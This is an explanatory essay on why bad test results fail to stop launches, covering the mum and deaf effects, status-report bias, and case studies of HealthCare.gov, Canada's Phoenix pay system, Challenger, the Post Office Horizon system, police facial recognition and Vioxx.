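Participants in the valve experiments read the analyst's figures themselves. In a real organization, the person who decides on a release usually hears about a test from someone else, and the bad news can lose its force in two ways. People who know about a problem may keep quiet or understate it, which researchers call the "mum effect". Decision makers may also receive a clear warning and override it, which is the "deaf effect".

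### Why staff keep quiet

In a 1970 laboratory experiment, Rosen and Tesser found that people were more reluctant to pass on bad news than good news, which they named the mum effect. *Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects* (Park, 2007) divides the decision to speak up into three steps, adapted from research on whistleblowers. An employee has to judge that someone ought to report the problem, accept personal responsibility for reporting it, and then be willing to do so. A tester who thinks a payment error is serious may still assume that reporting it is the team leader's job.

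Park asked students to imagine working on a software project with a serious fault in one of its two modules. Some students learned that they were responsible for the faulty module, and others learned that an outside vendor was. The project was due in either one month or twelve. Park analyzed the answers of 159 students, excluding 33 who failed a check on the scenario or didn't finish the questionnaire.

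Students were more willing to report the fault if they could blame the vendor or felt that time was short. The effects were modest. In Park's model, counting both direct and indirect effects, a rise of one standard deviation in the sense that the vendor was to blame went with a rise of about 0.26 standard deviations in willingness to report, compared with about 0.12 for urgency. The model explained 32 percent of the variation in willingness. According to Park, a 2001 experiment on wrongdoing and the impact of failure explained 24 percent. Keil, Smith and colleagues, in *'Why didn't somebody tell me?'* (2004), explained 38 percent using the organization's climate and how much more the employee knew than the managers.

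Students in an experiment risk nothing by speaking up, but Keil, Smith and colleagues have studied working project managers. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (2014) draws together 14 of their studies. In one, they reviewed the records of 56 experienced software project managers, who had written biased status reports 60 percent of the time. Optimistic bias was more than twice as common as pessimistic bias.

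Warnings weaken partly because people fear for their careers. One employee described raising problems repeatedly, until managers took the employee out to lunch and said that they "won't be needing you anymore". Project managers were more likely to write optimistic reports when the executive in charge had power over their careers, and less willing to be truthful about a project that a senior manager had repeatedly championed. Organizations appoint powerful sponsors to win resources for a project, but that power can make it harder for the sponsors to learn how the project is going. Government technology programs seem especially prone to biased reporting. *Biased project status reports* (Anandasivam and Premm, 2009), a survey of 91 professionals who had worked on government systems, found more bias in large, important projects with too few controls.

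People also keep quiet because they expect to solve the problem. Keil and colleagues found that employees were less likely to report a potential problem if they thought there was enough time to correct it. Legal protection for whistleblowers can reduce fear, but it doesn't give a developer who expects to fix the fault soon any more reason to report it.

### How a red status turns green

Many projects report their status as red for serious trouble, amber for some concern or green for on track. Suppose the testers mark the payment system red after its trial run. Their team leader reports amber because a fix for the most common error is due this week. The project manager has to combine ten items into one color. The other nine are green, so the manager reports "green, with one item to watch". The program head then tells the minister that the launch is on track. Each person could defend their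 report, but the minister now believes roughly the opposite of what the testers found.

Suppose that each of the three people between the testers and the minister improves the status color by one step 40 percent of the time and otherwise passes it on unchanged. A red status then reaches the minister as red 22 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), as amber 43 percent of the time, and as green 35 percent of the time. The 40 percent is roughly the share of optimistic reports that the 56 project managers' records imply, although those records did not measure bias in color steps.

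Keil and colleagues advise executives to ask people at several levels of the organization instead of relying on one report. In this example, one call to the testers would give the minister the 94 percent figure. The minister should also take any red status very seriously, because nobody here makes the status look worse than it is.

### Why managers ignore clear warnings

Keil and Robey coined the term "deaf effect" in 2001, in a study of auditors who had reported major problems in software projects to organizations that did not act on them. Cuellar (2007), in *A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response*, looked for causes in an experiment with 105 undergraduates. Each played a project leader who had received a report of serious problems and had to decide whether to put the system into use or hold it for further testing. Cuellar varied the credibility of the person reporting the problems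 and whether reporting them was part of that person's role.

Both factors affected whether the students considered the report relevant, and those who did were more willing to change course. How risky they thought the project was and how inclined they were to take risks also mattered. In an earlier experiment, *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (2006), Cuellar, Keil and Johnson had found that the messenger's gender influenced how relevant the message seemed. The recipient's gender may matter too. In *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation* (2014), Lee, Cuellar and colleagues found that men perceived less risk than women and were more likely to ignore the warning.

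Decision makers can reasonably discount a warning from someone who has often been wrong. But a person's official role is a poor guide to whether a test result is right, and their gender is irrelevant. The person who knows most about a payment error may be a junior tester whose duties don't include warning anyone.

Making auditors responsible for warnings does not solve the problem, because auditors told Keil and colleagues that executives often played down or ignored their reports too. Closer auditing can also make reporting worse. *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (2014), by Keil, Smith and two colleagues, describes projects in which teams thought the auditors' scrutiny was unfair and responded with defensive reports. The auditors concluded that the teams were deceptive or incompetent and scrutinized them more closely, which increased the distrust.

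A warning's effect depends on the messenger's relationship with the recipient as well as the messenger's authority. In two experiments reported in *Collaborative partner or opponent* (Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur, 2016), people were less willing to continue a project when the warning came from someone they saw as a partner rather than an opponent. The difference was smaller when the researchers described the outcomes as losses instead of gains. Officials facing a public delay are likely to see their options as losses, so even a trusted messenger may struggle to persuade them.

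### HealthCare.gov

The 2010 US Affordable Care Act provided for online marketplaces where people could buy private health insurance. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), an agency of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), built HealthCare.gov for the 36 states that used the federal marketplace. For a case study of the project, the HHS Office of Inspector General (2016) interviewed 86 officials, staff and contractors. It counted 18 detailed written warnings that CMS leaders or project managers received between July 2011 and July 2013.

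Two outside firms reviewed the project, and each reported to a different group. TurningPoint Global Solutions wrote 11 highly critical technical reports, which only CMS's technical staff received. In February 2013 it found a high number of coding defects, and in April it listed inadequate planning for the website's capacity among the ten greatest risks. McKinsey, a consulting firm the health secretary hired in early 2013, recommended putting a single leader in charge, but only senior officials received that advice. The deputy chief information officer, who led the technical work, said the technical staff did not know of McKinsey's findings. Some high-ranking White House officials also learned of a consulting firm's warning in April, according to press accounts cited by Keil and colleagues.

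CMS responded to the calls for a single leader by giving the role to its chief operating officer, on top of an already large job. It never formally announced the appointment or spelled out the responsibilities.

In July 2013, a fairly simple early part of the site, which let people create accounts, reached CMS late and with 105 defects, a test result that was hard to dismiss. CMS began to cut features from the launch, and in August it more than doubled its technical staff on the project. But the technical staff also began to avoid reporting further bad news, because they were too busy to answer executives' questions and believed they would succeed in the end. Technology officials at HHS asked for more information and did not get it. In Park's experiment, time pressure made students slightly more willing to speak up, but they did not have to choose between writing a report and fixing the software.

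The inspector general also found that the managers who did hear bad news heard it so often that it no longer alarmed them. CMS officials had seen other large projects work out despite trouble before launch, and many expected the same of this one. One technical official regarded the launch as a test, after which CMS would fix whatever went wrong.

By August, staff and contractors knew they could not finish testing the site's functions before the October 1 launch. The site's parts arrived too late for CMS to complete an end-to-end test, which checks whether they all work together.

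Security testing was also incomplete. Federal rules require a senior official to accept the remaining risk by signing an authorization before a system goes into operation. On September 24, CMS's chief information security officer objected that the main marketplace system did not reasonably meet the agency's security requirements. The chief information officer usually signed such authorizations, but the agency's leaders decided that someone more senior should sign this one. The head of CMS signed a six-month interim authorization on September 27, on condition that the agency carried out a plan to reduce the risks, including further security testing.

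This was in effect a waiver, and it shows that the security objection reached the top of the agency. The Administrator may still have known too little of the details. CMS's top security official later told Congress that the agency's leaders had not been "properly briefed" on the problems found in that week's testing.

On September 26, technical officials ran a limited performance test and found that the site could support far fewer simultaneous users than planned. They went straight to the company that supplied the computing capacity and asked it to double that capacity within 72 hours. The company did so, partly by renting planes to bring in equipment meant for other clients. A CMS official then told the Administrator and the government's chief technology officer that capacity was no longer a critical problem. Officials shared the bad result quickly and acted on it, but they added hardware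 and kept the launch date.

HealthCare.gov began to fail within two hours of its launch, and six people chose a health plan on the first day. The site had 250,000 simultaneous users, which the chief technology officer put at five times the expected number, but it also had serious software faults. The worst immediate bottleneck was the system for creating accounts and verifying identity. Its contractor said it had not known that every visitor would have to go through that system.

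### Phoenix

Canada's government launched its Phoenix pay system in February 2016 to replace a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. Three executives at Public Services and Procurement Canada ran the project. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), they knew about serious faults and launched the system anyway.

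The trouble began with a budget shortfall. The government had approved C$155 million to build and introduce the Phoenix pay system, but in 2012 the contractor, IBM, put the cost at C$274 million. The department did not consider asking for more money. Instead, the executives removed or postponed more than 100 pay functions, including retroactive pay processing, and planned to add the important ones after every department had moved to Phoenix. They also decided not to test some functions.

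The department had planned to pilot Phoenix in a single department first. In June 2015, the executives canceled the pilot because the system was unstable and had major defects, and they could not reschedule it without delaying the launch. They should have postponed the launch because of the defects, but instead they skipped the test that would have shown whether Phoenix was ready.

The auditors later examined 111 of the 984 functions that were supposed to be in place at launch and found that 30 were missing. Of the other 81, 20 percent (about 16) had failed their tests, and the department had not retested them. The department had also never tested Phoenix as a whole.

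The government was also moving pay work from 46 departments to a new center in Miramichi, New Brunswick. It expected each pay advisor there to handle 200 employees' files, and then 400 once they were using Phoenix. By July 2015, the department knew that each advisor could handle only about 150, but the executives kept the target of 400 and did not hire more advisors.

The readiness reports went through a change similar to the one from red to green. Departments filled in checklists, which the procurement department summarized in dashboards. In January 2016, the checklists described mismatched data and warned that hundreds of employees might receive the wrong pay or none. But the February dashboards rated the departments as ready. The procurement department could not explain to the auditors how it had calculated some of the ratings.

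Two outside reviews of Phoenix reached different conclusions. The procurement department hired S.i. Systems, which concluded in January that Phoenix was ready, even though it had found security risks and untested contingency plans. The Phoenix executives had authority over these reviewers, helped write their interview questions, and approved a list of interviewees that included only project staff. The Treasury Board Secretariat, a central agency that oversees departments' spending and administration, hired Gartner. On February 11, Gartner warned that Phoenix might not pay people accurately or on time. It recommended starting with a few departments that had simple pay needs and running the old system alongside the new one. The executives did not consider Gartner's findings before the launch.

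Fourteen departments and agencies raised significant concerns, including incomplete and unsuccessful testing, just before a meeting of more than 30 senior officials on January 29. The procurement department's representatives assured the officials that they had solved these problems or had procedures for dealing with them. They acknowledged more than 100 outstanding defects but said staff could work around them by hand. The committee could only give advice and had no power to stop the launch.

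On February 18, six days before the launch, the Phoenix executives told their deputy minister, the department's top civil servant, that everything was ready. Their briefing documents mentioned none of the significant problems. The deputy minister had no independent source of information. The department had planned four internal audits of Phoenix but carried out none, and the three executives or people who reported to them chaired nearly all the project's committees. Nobody documented the decision to launch.

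In April 2016, 30 percent of employees had errors in their pay, and a year later about 51 percent did. By June 2017, uncorrected overpayments and underpayments totaled more than C$520 million. The Auditor General concluded that Phoenix had cost the government hundreds of millions of dollars. Asking for the missing C$119 million in 2012 might well have been cheaper, although more money would not have guaranteed a working system.

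### Would better reporting have stopped either launch?

At CMS, technical staff had the reports on the software, senior officials had the advice on management, and nobody had both the authority and the complete information needed to change the plan. In Canada, the information stopped at three executives, who had most of the facts and, in practice, the power to launch. The mum effect kept the warnings from the deputy minister, but the executives showed something closer to the deaf effect. The Auditor General found that they did not understand the importance of the warnings they received, so another report would probably have achieved little.

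Better reporting in the last weeks would probably not have delayed HealthCare.gov either. The inspector general found no sign that CMS's leaders had seriously discussed a delay, even though many meetings covered how far behind the project was. The contractor building the site, CGI Federal, did not ask for a delay because the White House had publicly committed to October 1. Some officials feared that missing the date would help opponents in Congress repeal the law. One communications official recalled that by September the only question was how to prepare the public for problems.

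Some staff also wrongly believed that the law required the website to open on October 1, when it actually required insurance coverage to begin by January 1, 2014. CMS had delayed a launch before, opening the website for Medicare's drug benefit about three weeks late. Accurate information about the deadline might have helped as much as more information about the defects.

Earlier reporting could have made a greater difference. If CMS's leaders had understood the technical reports in April, they could have added staff and cut features months sooner, without moving the launch date. The inspector general suggests that more open communication might have brought in extra people earlier. After the launch, CMS made the site usable for large numbers of people within two months, with help from outside engineers. A two-month delay might not have produced the same result, because the public failure brought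 in those engineers and persuaded everyone to change how they worked.

Better reporting had a greater chance of stopping Phoenix, because the deputy minister responsible for it had not heard the bad news. The Auditor General of Canada believes that complete information could have led the deputy minister to a different decision. A delay would still have been difficult, because the procurement department had told other departments that it lacked the money and pay advisors to keep the old system going, and it had already moved much of the work to Miramichi. The deputy minister would have had eight months to find an alternative after learning of the problems when the executives canceled the pilot, but only six days after learning of them on February 18.

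## How a known failure is reclassified as acceptable

Phoenix launched with more than 100 known defects. The procurement department admitted this to senior officials at a meeting in January 2016, but described the defects as problems that staff could work around by hand. The department no longer treated them as a reason to delay the launch.

Suppose the welfare ministry bars the payment system from launching with any open fault of the highest severity, and testers give that grade to an error that underpays some disabled people. The program can regrade the fault as moderate because it affects few households, or a board can waive the rule. The program can also accept a workaround, such as having clerks check those payments by hand, or a promise that developers will fix the error in the spring. The program head can ask the testers to prove that the launch would hurt someone, even though the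 program previously had to prove that the system was safe. Organizations sometimes rewrite the rule itself, as AI companies have done with some of their safety thresholds.

Any of these decisions may be justified. Testers sometimes overrate a fault, and checking 200 payments a week may be easy for clerks. But the software still makes the same error, and the workaround depends on people having time for it, which Phoenix's pay advisors did not have.

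Regrading a fault can also have a more lasting effect than overriding it. If a minister overrides a severe fault, it is still listed as severe at the next meeting, whereas a fault that staff have regraded is listed as moderate.

### When a waiver is worth the risk

*Assessment of Back-up Plan, Delay, and Waiver Options at Project Gate Reviews* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2017) presents a method for deciding what to do when a project reaches a gate with a test failed or unfinished. The project team estimates the cost and probability of each outcome, then compares the expected value of a waiver, a delay and a switch to a backup plan. The paper applies the method to two decisions at BP, which was expanding an offshore platform in the Gulf of Mexico.

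In one case, BP had not finished testing a tool for inspecting pipes of two different diameters. Continuing under a waiver would cost $5 million, plus $19.5 million if the tool still wasn't ready at the next gate. The project managers gave it a 70 percent chance of success, so the expected cost was about $11 million. By their estimates, the backup plan of using two separate tools would cost about $19 million on average, and a delay would cost at least $25 million. The team took the waiver, and the tool passed its test within two quarters.

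The other case involved an underwater control unit that had not yet had its pressure test. Finishing it would cost $2.1 million, but a failure would cost another $35 million, because by then it would be too late to develop the preferred backup. Switching immediately to a proven unit would cost $5.8 million. The waiver was the cheaper choice only if the new unit had at least about a 90 percent chance of success. The technology specialists estimated 80 percent, which put the waiver's expected cost at $9.1 million, and the project managers estimated 50 percent, which put it at $19.6 million. The team applied for the waiver anyway and got it.

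The team explained that the new unit cost less to develop. The team was managing its budget for the current phase, and a failure would show up in a later one. The choice may have been defensible, since a report to senior management also mentioned that the new unit gave the system more redundancy, which the calculation left out. Two cases can't show how often engineers choose waivers badly, but they do show that a waiver can be sensible and that it becomes much more dangerous when it uses up the time needed for the alternative. Setting an early date for a second review would reduce that danger, but none of the teams Olechowski and colleagues observed considered doing so.

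### Challenger's O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The presidential Rogers Commission investigated and traced the accident to a joint in one of the two solid-fuel boosters. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary, were supposed to keep hot gas from escaping through each joint. Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the work.

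The design allowed for no erosion of the O-rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas removed 0.053 inches from a primary ring about 0.28 inches thick, but the shuttle returned safely. When erosion recurred in 1984, engineers calculated that the gas could remove at most 0.090 inches and found in laboratory tests that a ring missing 0.095 inches would still seal. Erosion, which had been a sign that the joint was not working as designed, became an expected effect with a safe limit. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, objected that nobody understood why the damage varied so much between flights, so NASA had no basis for calling the difference a safety margin.

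The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied this record for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and called the pattern "normalization of deviance", the gradual acceptance of a known fault because earlier instances did no harm. In her account, engineers repeated the same steps for years. They noticed a sign of danger, officially recorded it, reviewed the evidence and officially accepted the risk. Each successful launch then made it easier to accept the risk again.

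A run of successes is weaker evidence than it seems. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last mission. Even if the boosters had a 1 in 25 chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight, the program would have had a 38 percent chance of completing 24 flights without a disaster. Feynman found that NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle as low as 1 in 100,000, while some working engineers put it near 1 in 100.

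In December 1982, Marshall raised the joint's rating to Criticality 1, the category for parts that have no backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle, after tests had shown that pressure could bend the joint so far open that the secondary ring might not seal. But in March 1983 a NASA official waived the requirement for a backup, and flights continued. Some documents still listed the secondary ring as a working backup.

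In April 1985, gas eroded 0.171 inches of a primary ring in a different joint, at a booster's nozzle, and reached the secondary ring. This was far more than a ring could lose and still seal in the laboratory tests. Marshall imposed a launch constraint, a formal finding that a problem was serious enough to stop a launch. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, waived the constraint for each of the next six flights, and again for Challenger. The senior officials who made the final launch decision did not know about the constraint or the waivers. Five days before the launch, an entry in Marshall's tracking system marked the O-ring problem as closed, although Thiokol was still working on a better joint.

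### The flights missing from the chart

Cold rubber is stiffer and takes longer to fill a gap. After a launch in January 1985, when the joints were at 53°F, engineers found soot that had blown past the primary O-rings in two joints. On the eve of Challenger's launch, the forecast low was about 18°F, and Thiokol expected the O-rings to be at about 29°F.

The Rogers Commission counted damage in the joints between booster segments on all four earlier flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. To see this difference, the engineers needed to include the flights without damage. The seven flights with damage had joint temperatures of 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, which on their own don't suggest that cold matters much.

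If temperature had made no difference and the seven damaged flights had been spread at random among the 24, the chance of the four coldest all being damaged would be about 1 in 300. This somewhat overstates the evidence for a temperature effect, because the line between cold and warm flights was easy to choose after the fact. The data also couldn't show what would happen at 29°F, 24 degrees colder than any previous launch.

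Edward Tufte, who writes about statistical graphics, later blamed the engineers' charts for hiding the pattern. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had opposed the launch, and several coauthors replied that on that evening the engineers did not have the temperatures for all the flights. In a July 1985 memo, Boisjoly had warned Thiokol's management that the joint could cause a catastrophe and loss of life.

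### The burden of proof changes sides

On the evening of January 27, Thiokol's engineers told NASA in a teleconference that the shuttle should not launch if the O-rings were colder than 53°F. Mulloy objected that they were inventing a new launch rule the night before a flight, and asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" George Hardy, another Marshall official, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

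Thiokol asked for a few minutes to confer and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague argued again for waiting. Jerald Mason, a senior executive, then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers voted to recommend the launch, and no engineer spoke in favor of it. The managers conceded to NASA that the cold would slow the primary ring. They argued that the secondary ring would seal if the primary did not, although NASA had officially stopped relying on that backup three years earlier.

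Boisjoly testified that the engineers had been expected to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe", and Lund gave the commission a similar account. Nobody could prove that a launch at 29°F was safe or unsafe, because nobody had tried one. That lack of data would have been enough to stop the launch if Thiokol had needed to show that it was safe. Because the engineers had to show that it was dangerous instead, Thiokol reversed its recommendation without any new evidence about the joint.

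### Drift or a manager's choice?

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. It also criticized the pressure to fly more often. NASA had launched nine shuttle missions in 1985 and planned to launch 24 a year by 1990. A House of Representatives committee agreed that this pressure had made launches less safe, but put more weight on several years of poor technical decisions by senior people at NASA and its contractors.

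Vaughan argued that managers were following official procedures, such as waivers and criticality grades, and did not knowingly risk the astronauts' lives to keep to a schedule. Thiokol's engineers had themselves accepted the erosion before earlier flights. On the evening before the launch, they argued for a 53°F limit with less numerical evidence than NASA normally expected. In Vaughan's account, schedule pressure mattered because it had shaped what everyone regarded as normal.

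Vaughan's explanation fits the years from 1981 to 1985 well, because engineers and managers agreed on most of those decisions. It fits the teleconference less well. Thiokol's managers received no new data during the break, and they overruled the people who knew the joint best. Marshall's managers also demanded much stronger evidence for a delay than for a launch. Still, years of accepted erosion help explain why Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation in half an hour. If Vaughan is even partly right, replacing the managers would not have changed the routine of review and acceptance. NASA made its safety engineers more independent only after it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003.

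### Horizon

In 1999, Britain's state-owned Post Office accepted Horizon, a computer system that would handle the accounts of about 18,000 branches. ICL Pathway, part of the Japanese company Fujitsu, supplied the system. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of the branches, and the Post Office made them repay shortfalls in their accounts.

The contract sorted faults found in acceptance testing into high, medium and low severity, and the Post Office could refuse the system over a single high-severity fault. ICL Pathway needed acceptance to be paid, so the two sides fought over how to grade faults, as contracts, minutes and testimony published by the public inquiry show. During a trial in about 300 branches, some records of counter transactions did not match the data that reached the Post Office's central accounts. Terminals also froze, and staff had to restart them. The Post Office considered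 both problems severe, while ICL Pathway argued for lower grades.

The Post Office accepted Horizon on September 24, 1999, under a supplementary agreement. The disputed faults became problems for ICL Pathway to correct under agreed plans, instead of grounds for refusing the system. ICL Pathway also promised to add a control to detect mismatched accounts. Installation in further branches would pause around the new year and continue only if the system met set targets. The Post Office agreed to resume installation in January 2000.

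On paper, this resembled the waiver with a second review that the BP teams had not considered, and it gave the Post Office some leverage. But the additional control would detect mismatches without necessarily removing their causes. An internal ICL Pathway audit in late 1999 had recommended reconsidering whether to rewrite part of the counter software. In May 2000, having decided to accept the cost of continued maintenance, the company's managers closed that recommendation before anyone had replaced the faulty part, as had happened with the O-ring entry at Marshall.

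An error rate that is tolerable for the system as a whole can be ruinous for an individual. Suppose one weekly branch account in 200 contains an error. A supplier could reasonably call the system 99.5 percent accurate, but with 18,000 branches there would be 90 wrong accounts every week. A company that used those accounts only to plan its cash deliveries might accept that, but the Post Office also used them as evidence in court.

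Courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters and others in cases that relied on Horizon, and the Post Office brought most of the prosecutions. The High Court found in 2019 that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls, and Parliament quashed convictions in 2024. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) reports that some people had to repay small sums and others went to prison. The inquiry's chair, Wyn Williams, found that the Post Office's leaders should have known about the faults but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*).

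The acceptance dispute does not prove that any particular fault from 1999 caused a later prosecution. A mismatch in the central accounts need not produce a shortfall at a branch, and the software changed over the years. The first volume of the inquiry's report covers the human impact and compensation. The rest had not yet been published when Williams gave his July update (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*).

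### Police facial recognition

British police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect with about 19 million custody photographs. They run around 25,000 such searches a month in the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software scores how closely each photograph resembles the suspect and returns those that score above an adjustable match threshold. Raising the threshold removes false matches but also loses some correct ones.

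The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, to test the software. For its report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the laboratory searched a database of about 180,000 images for 401 volunteers. The database contained another picture of the volunteer in only some of the searches, so any match in the rest was false.

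| Match threshold | Correct match found | False match, all volunteers | False match, white women | False match, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 14.9% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.8, searches produced false matches for 0.04 percent of white volunteers' pictures, 4.0 percent of Asian volunteers' and 5.5 percent of Black volunteers'. The rate for Black women was almost 100 times the rate for white women. That ratio is imprecise because the rate for white women was so close to zero, but the gap is much too large to be sampling error. At lower thresholds the ratio is smaller, but searches falsely match far more people in every group.

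The police knew about the bias for more than a year before the public did. In *Police* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, a Home Office minister said that the laboratory shared its first findings with the ministry in March 2024. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, according to National Police Chiefs' Council documents cited in Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The council ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the change the following month after police forces complained. Ministers first heard about the bias that same month. The Home Office published the test results in December 2025.

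The forces complained that the higher threshold gave them too few leads, and that a once effective tactic now produced results of limited benefit. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 percent. At 25,000 searches a month, about 10,500 fewer would return a possible match. The council acknowledged in its documents that the change had significantly reduced the bias, but described a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

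These figures don't show how many useful leads the police lost, because the possible matches include false ones. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7 percent of the correct matches, whereas three-quarters of the police searches that had returned possible matches no longer did. Many of the missing results may have been false. But the volunteers' pictures were generally good, and blurred images from security cameras may give low scores even when the match is correct. To choose between these explanations, the police would have had to check how many of the lost matches were correct.

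The council and the Home Office refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use, but the Home Office says the operational setting finds the correct person, if present, in more than 99 percent of searches. In the laboratory's results, this corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the bias is clearly visible. The Home Office said the problem arises "in a limited set of circumstances".

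Its main argument for continuing was that people check the results. A trained operator and an investigating officer must both examine any possible match, and officers must look for other evidence before they act on it. These checks may well prevent most wrongful arrests, but they were already in place before the test, and the laboratory did not test whether they corrected the bias. The police reissued their training and guidance. The Home Office also bought a replacement algorithm, which it planned to try in early 2026, and asked the police inspectorate to examine whether the bias had affected anyone.

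By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to the council's documents. Nobody knew how many people the police had questioned after a false match. As at Thiokol, people who wanted to continue could point to the lack of proven harm, although nobody had looked for harm systematically. Much like the insulated manager, the forces gained the additional leads while people whose photographs were in the database bore the risk of a false match.

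Police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee local forces, concluded that police had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards in place", DIGIT reported. In the House of Lords, Jenny Jones of the Green Party asked for police to stop using it until it was improved (Hansard, 2025). The minister replied that the government had requested an urgent report from the inspectorate, and the software stayed in use.

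In November 2026, the government announced plans for a law on police use of biometrics. The plans in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) include an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. The existing data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had no chance to object when the police lowered the threshold again in 2024. According to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the regulator learned of the bias only about a week before publishing the statement on December 5, 2025, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

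## How unfavorable drug-trial results are reinterpreted

Drug companies usually have less freedom to redefine a bad result than the Post Office or the police had, because they write down what they will measure and how they will analyze it before a trial starts, and they assign patients to treatments at random. But someone still has to interpret a bad result. Merck kept selling its painkiller Vioxx for almost four years after the publication of a trial in which patients taking it had several times as many heart attacks as those taking an older drug. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after its maker had stopped both main trials because they seemed likely to fail.

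### Where a trial leaves room for argument

Suppose a trial compares a new drug with an older one, called the comparator, and heart attacks occur in 20 of 4,000 patients on the new drug and 4 of 4,000 on the comparator. The new drug may cause heart attacks, or the comparator may prevent them. A third group taking a placebo would help show which.

The primary endpoint is the outcome that researchers choose in advance as the main measure of success. They recruit enough patients to measure it reliably, but that number may be far too small to measure a rare side effect. The company can then truthfully say that the trial succeeded and that the evidence on the side effect is uncertain.

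Researchers also set a cut-off date, after which they stop counting events, and an early date can hide unfavorable results. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a trial of celecoxib, another painkiller, in which researchers reported fewer ulcers after six months of treatment. They already had the full 12-month results, which showed no advantage over the comparison drugs.

If a drug fails overall, a company can look for a subgroup of patients in which it seems to work. Suppose the drug does nothing, and the company tests it separately in 20 independent subgroups, such as patients in 20 countries. At the usual 5 percent level, each test has a 5 percent chance of finding an effect that isn't there. The chance of at least one false positive is

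1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64 percent. Half of these errors would make the drug look harmful, so the chance of at least one in the drug's favor is about 40 percent. The company could hold each test to a stricter 0.25 percent level, which brings the overall chance of a false positive back to about 5 percent, but it would then miss more real effects. Real subgroups also overlap, which changes the exact figures.

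A post hoc analysis is one that analysts choose after seeing the data. They may look at a subgroup, use a different statistical model, or remove a few unusual patients. The calculation above depends on knowing that there were 20 tests, but with a post hoc analysis nobody knows how many others the analysts would have tried if the first had disappointed them.

### Vioxx

Older painkillers such as naproxen can cause ulcers and bleeding because they block an enzyme that protects the stomach. Vioxx (rofecoxib), which the FDA approved in May 1999, largely spares that enzyme. Merck hoped to show that it was easier on the stomach, and the VIGOR trial tested this in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) reported that 56 patients on Vioxx had serious stomach or upper intestinal problems,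 and 121 on naproxen did. The Vioxx patients took twice the highest dose approved for long-term use, which made this a demanding test of the drug's effect on the stomach.

The article also reported that 0.4 percent of patients on Vioxx and 0.1 percent on naproxen had heart attacks, but it did not give the number of heart attacks. It described the difference as a reduction with naproxen, giving a relative risk of 0.2, rather than as a fivefold increase with Vioxx. The *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the article, later gave the numbers and added three heart attacks that the article had left out.

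| Patients | Heart attacks on Vioxx | Heart attacks on naproxen | Relative risk with Vioxx | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, without the three | 17 | 4 | 4.25 | 1.39 to 17.37 |
| All, with the three | 20 | 4 | 5.00 | 1.68 to 20.13 |
| No recognized need for aspirin, without the three | 9 | 4 | 2.25 | 0.63 to 10.02 |
| No recognized need for aspirin, with the three | 12 | 4 | 3.00 | 0.91 to 12.78 |

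Merck explained the result by saying that naproxen had protected patients' hearts, as aspirin does. This was plausible because naproxen makes blood less likely to clot and Vioxx does not, and the researchers had recognized this possibility when they arranged for independent committees to assess heart problems. But to account for 20 heart attacks on Vioxx against 4 on naproxen, naproxen would have had to prevent 80 percent of them, far more than aspirin does. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show how much of the gap came from each drug. The small number of events added to the doubt, and deaths from cardiovascular causes were equally common in both groups.

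The article also offered reassurance about patients who did not need aspirin, reporting that the difference in heart attacks between the drugs was not statistically significant in that group. The remaining patients, about 4 percent of the total, had a history of heart disease or stroke that called for aspirin but were not taking it, and they had 38 percent of the heart attacks. The trial was too small to show whether Vioxx was safe for people who did not need aspirin, since the data for those patients were compatible with anything from a modest reduction in heart attacks to a tenfold increase.

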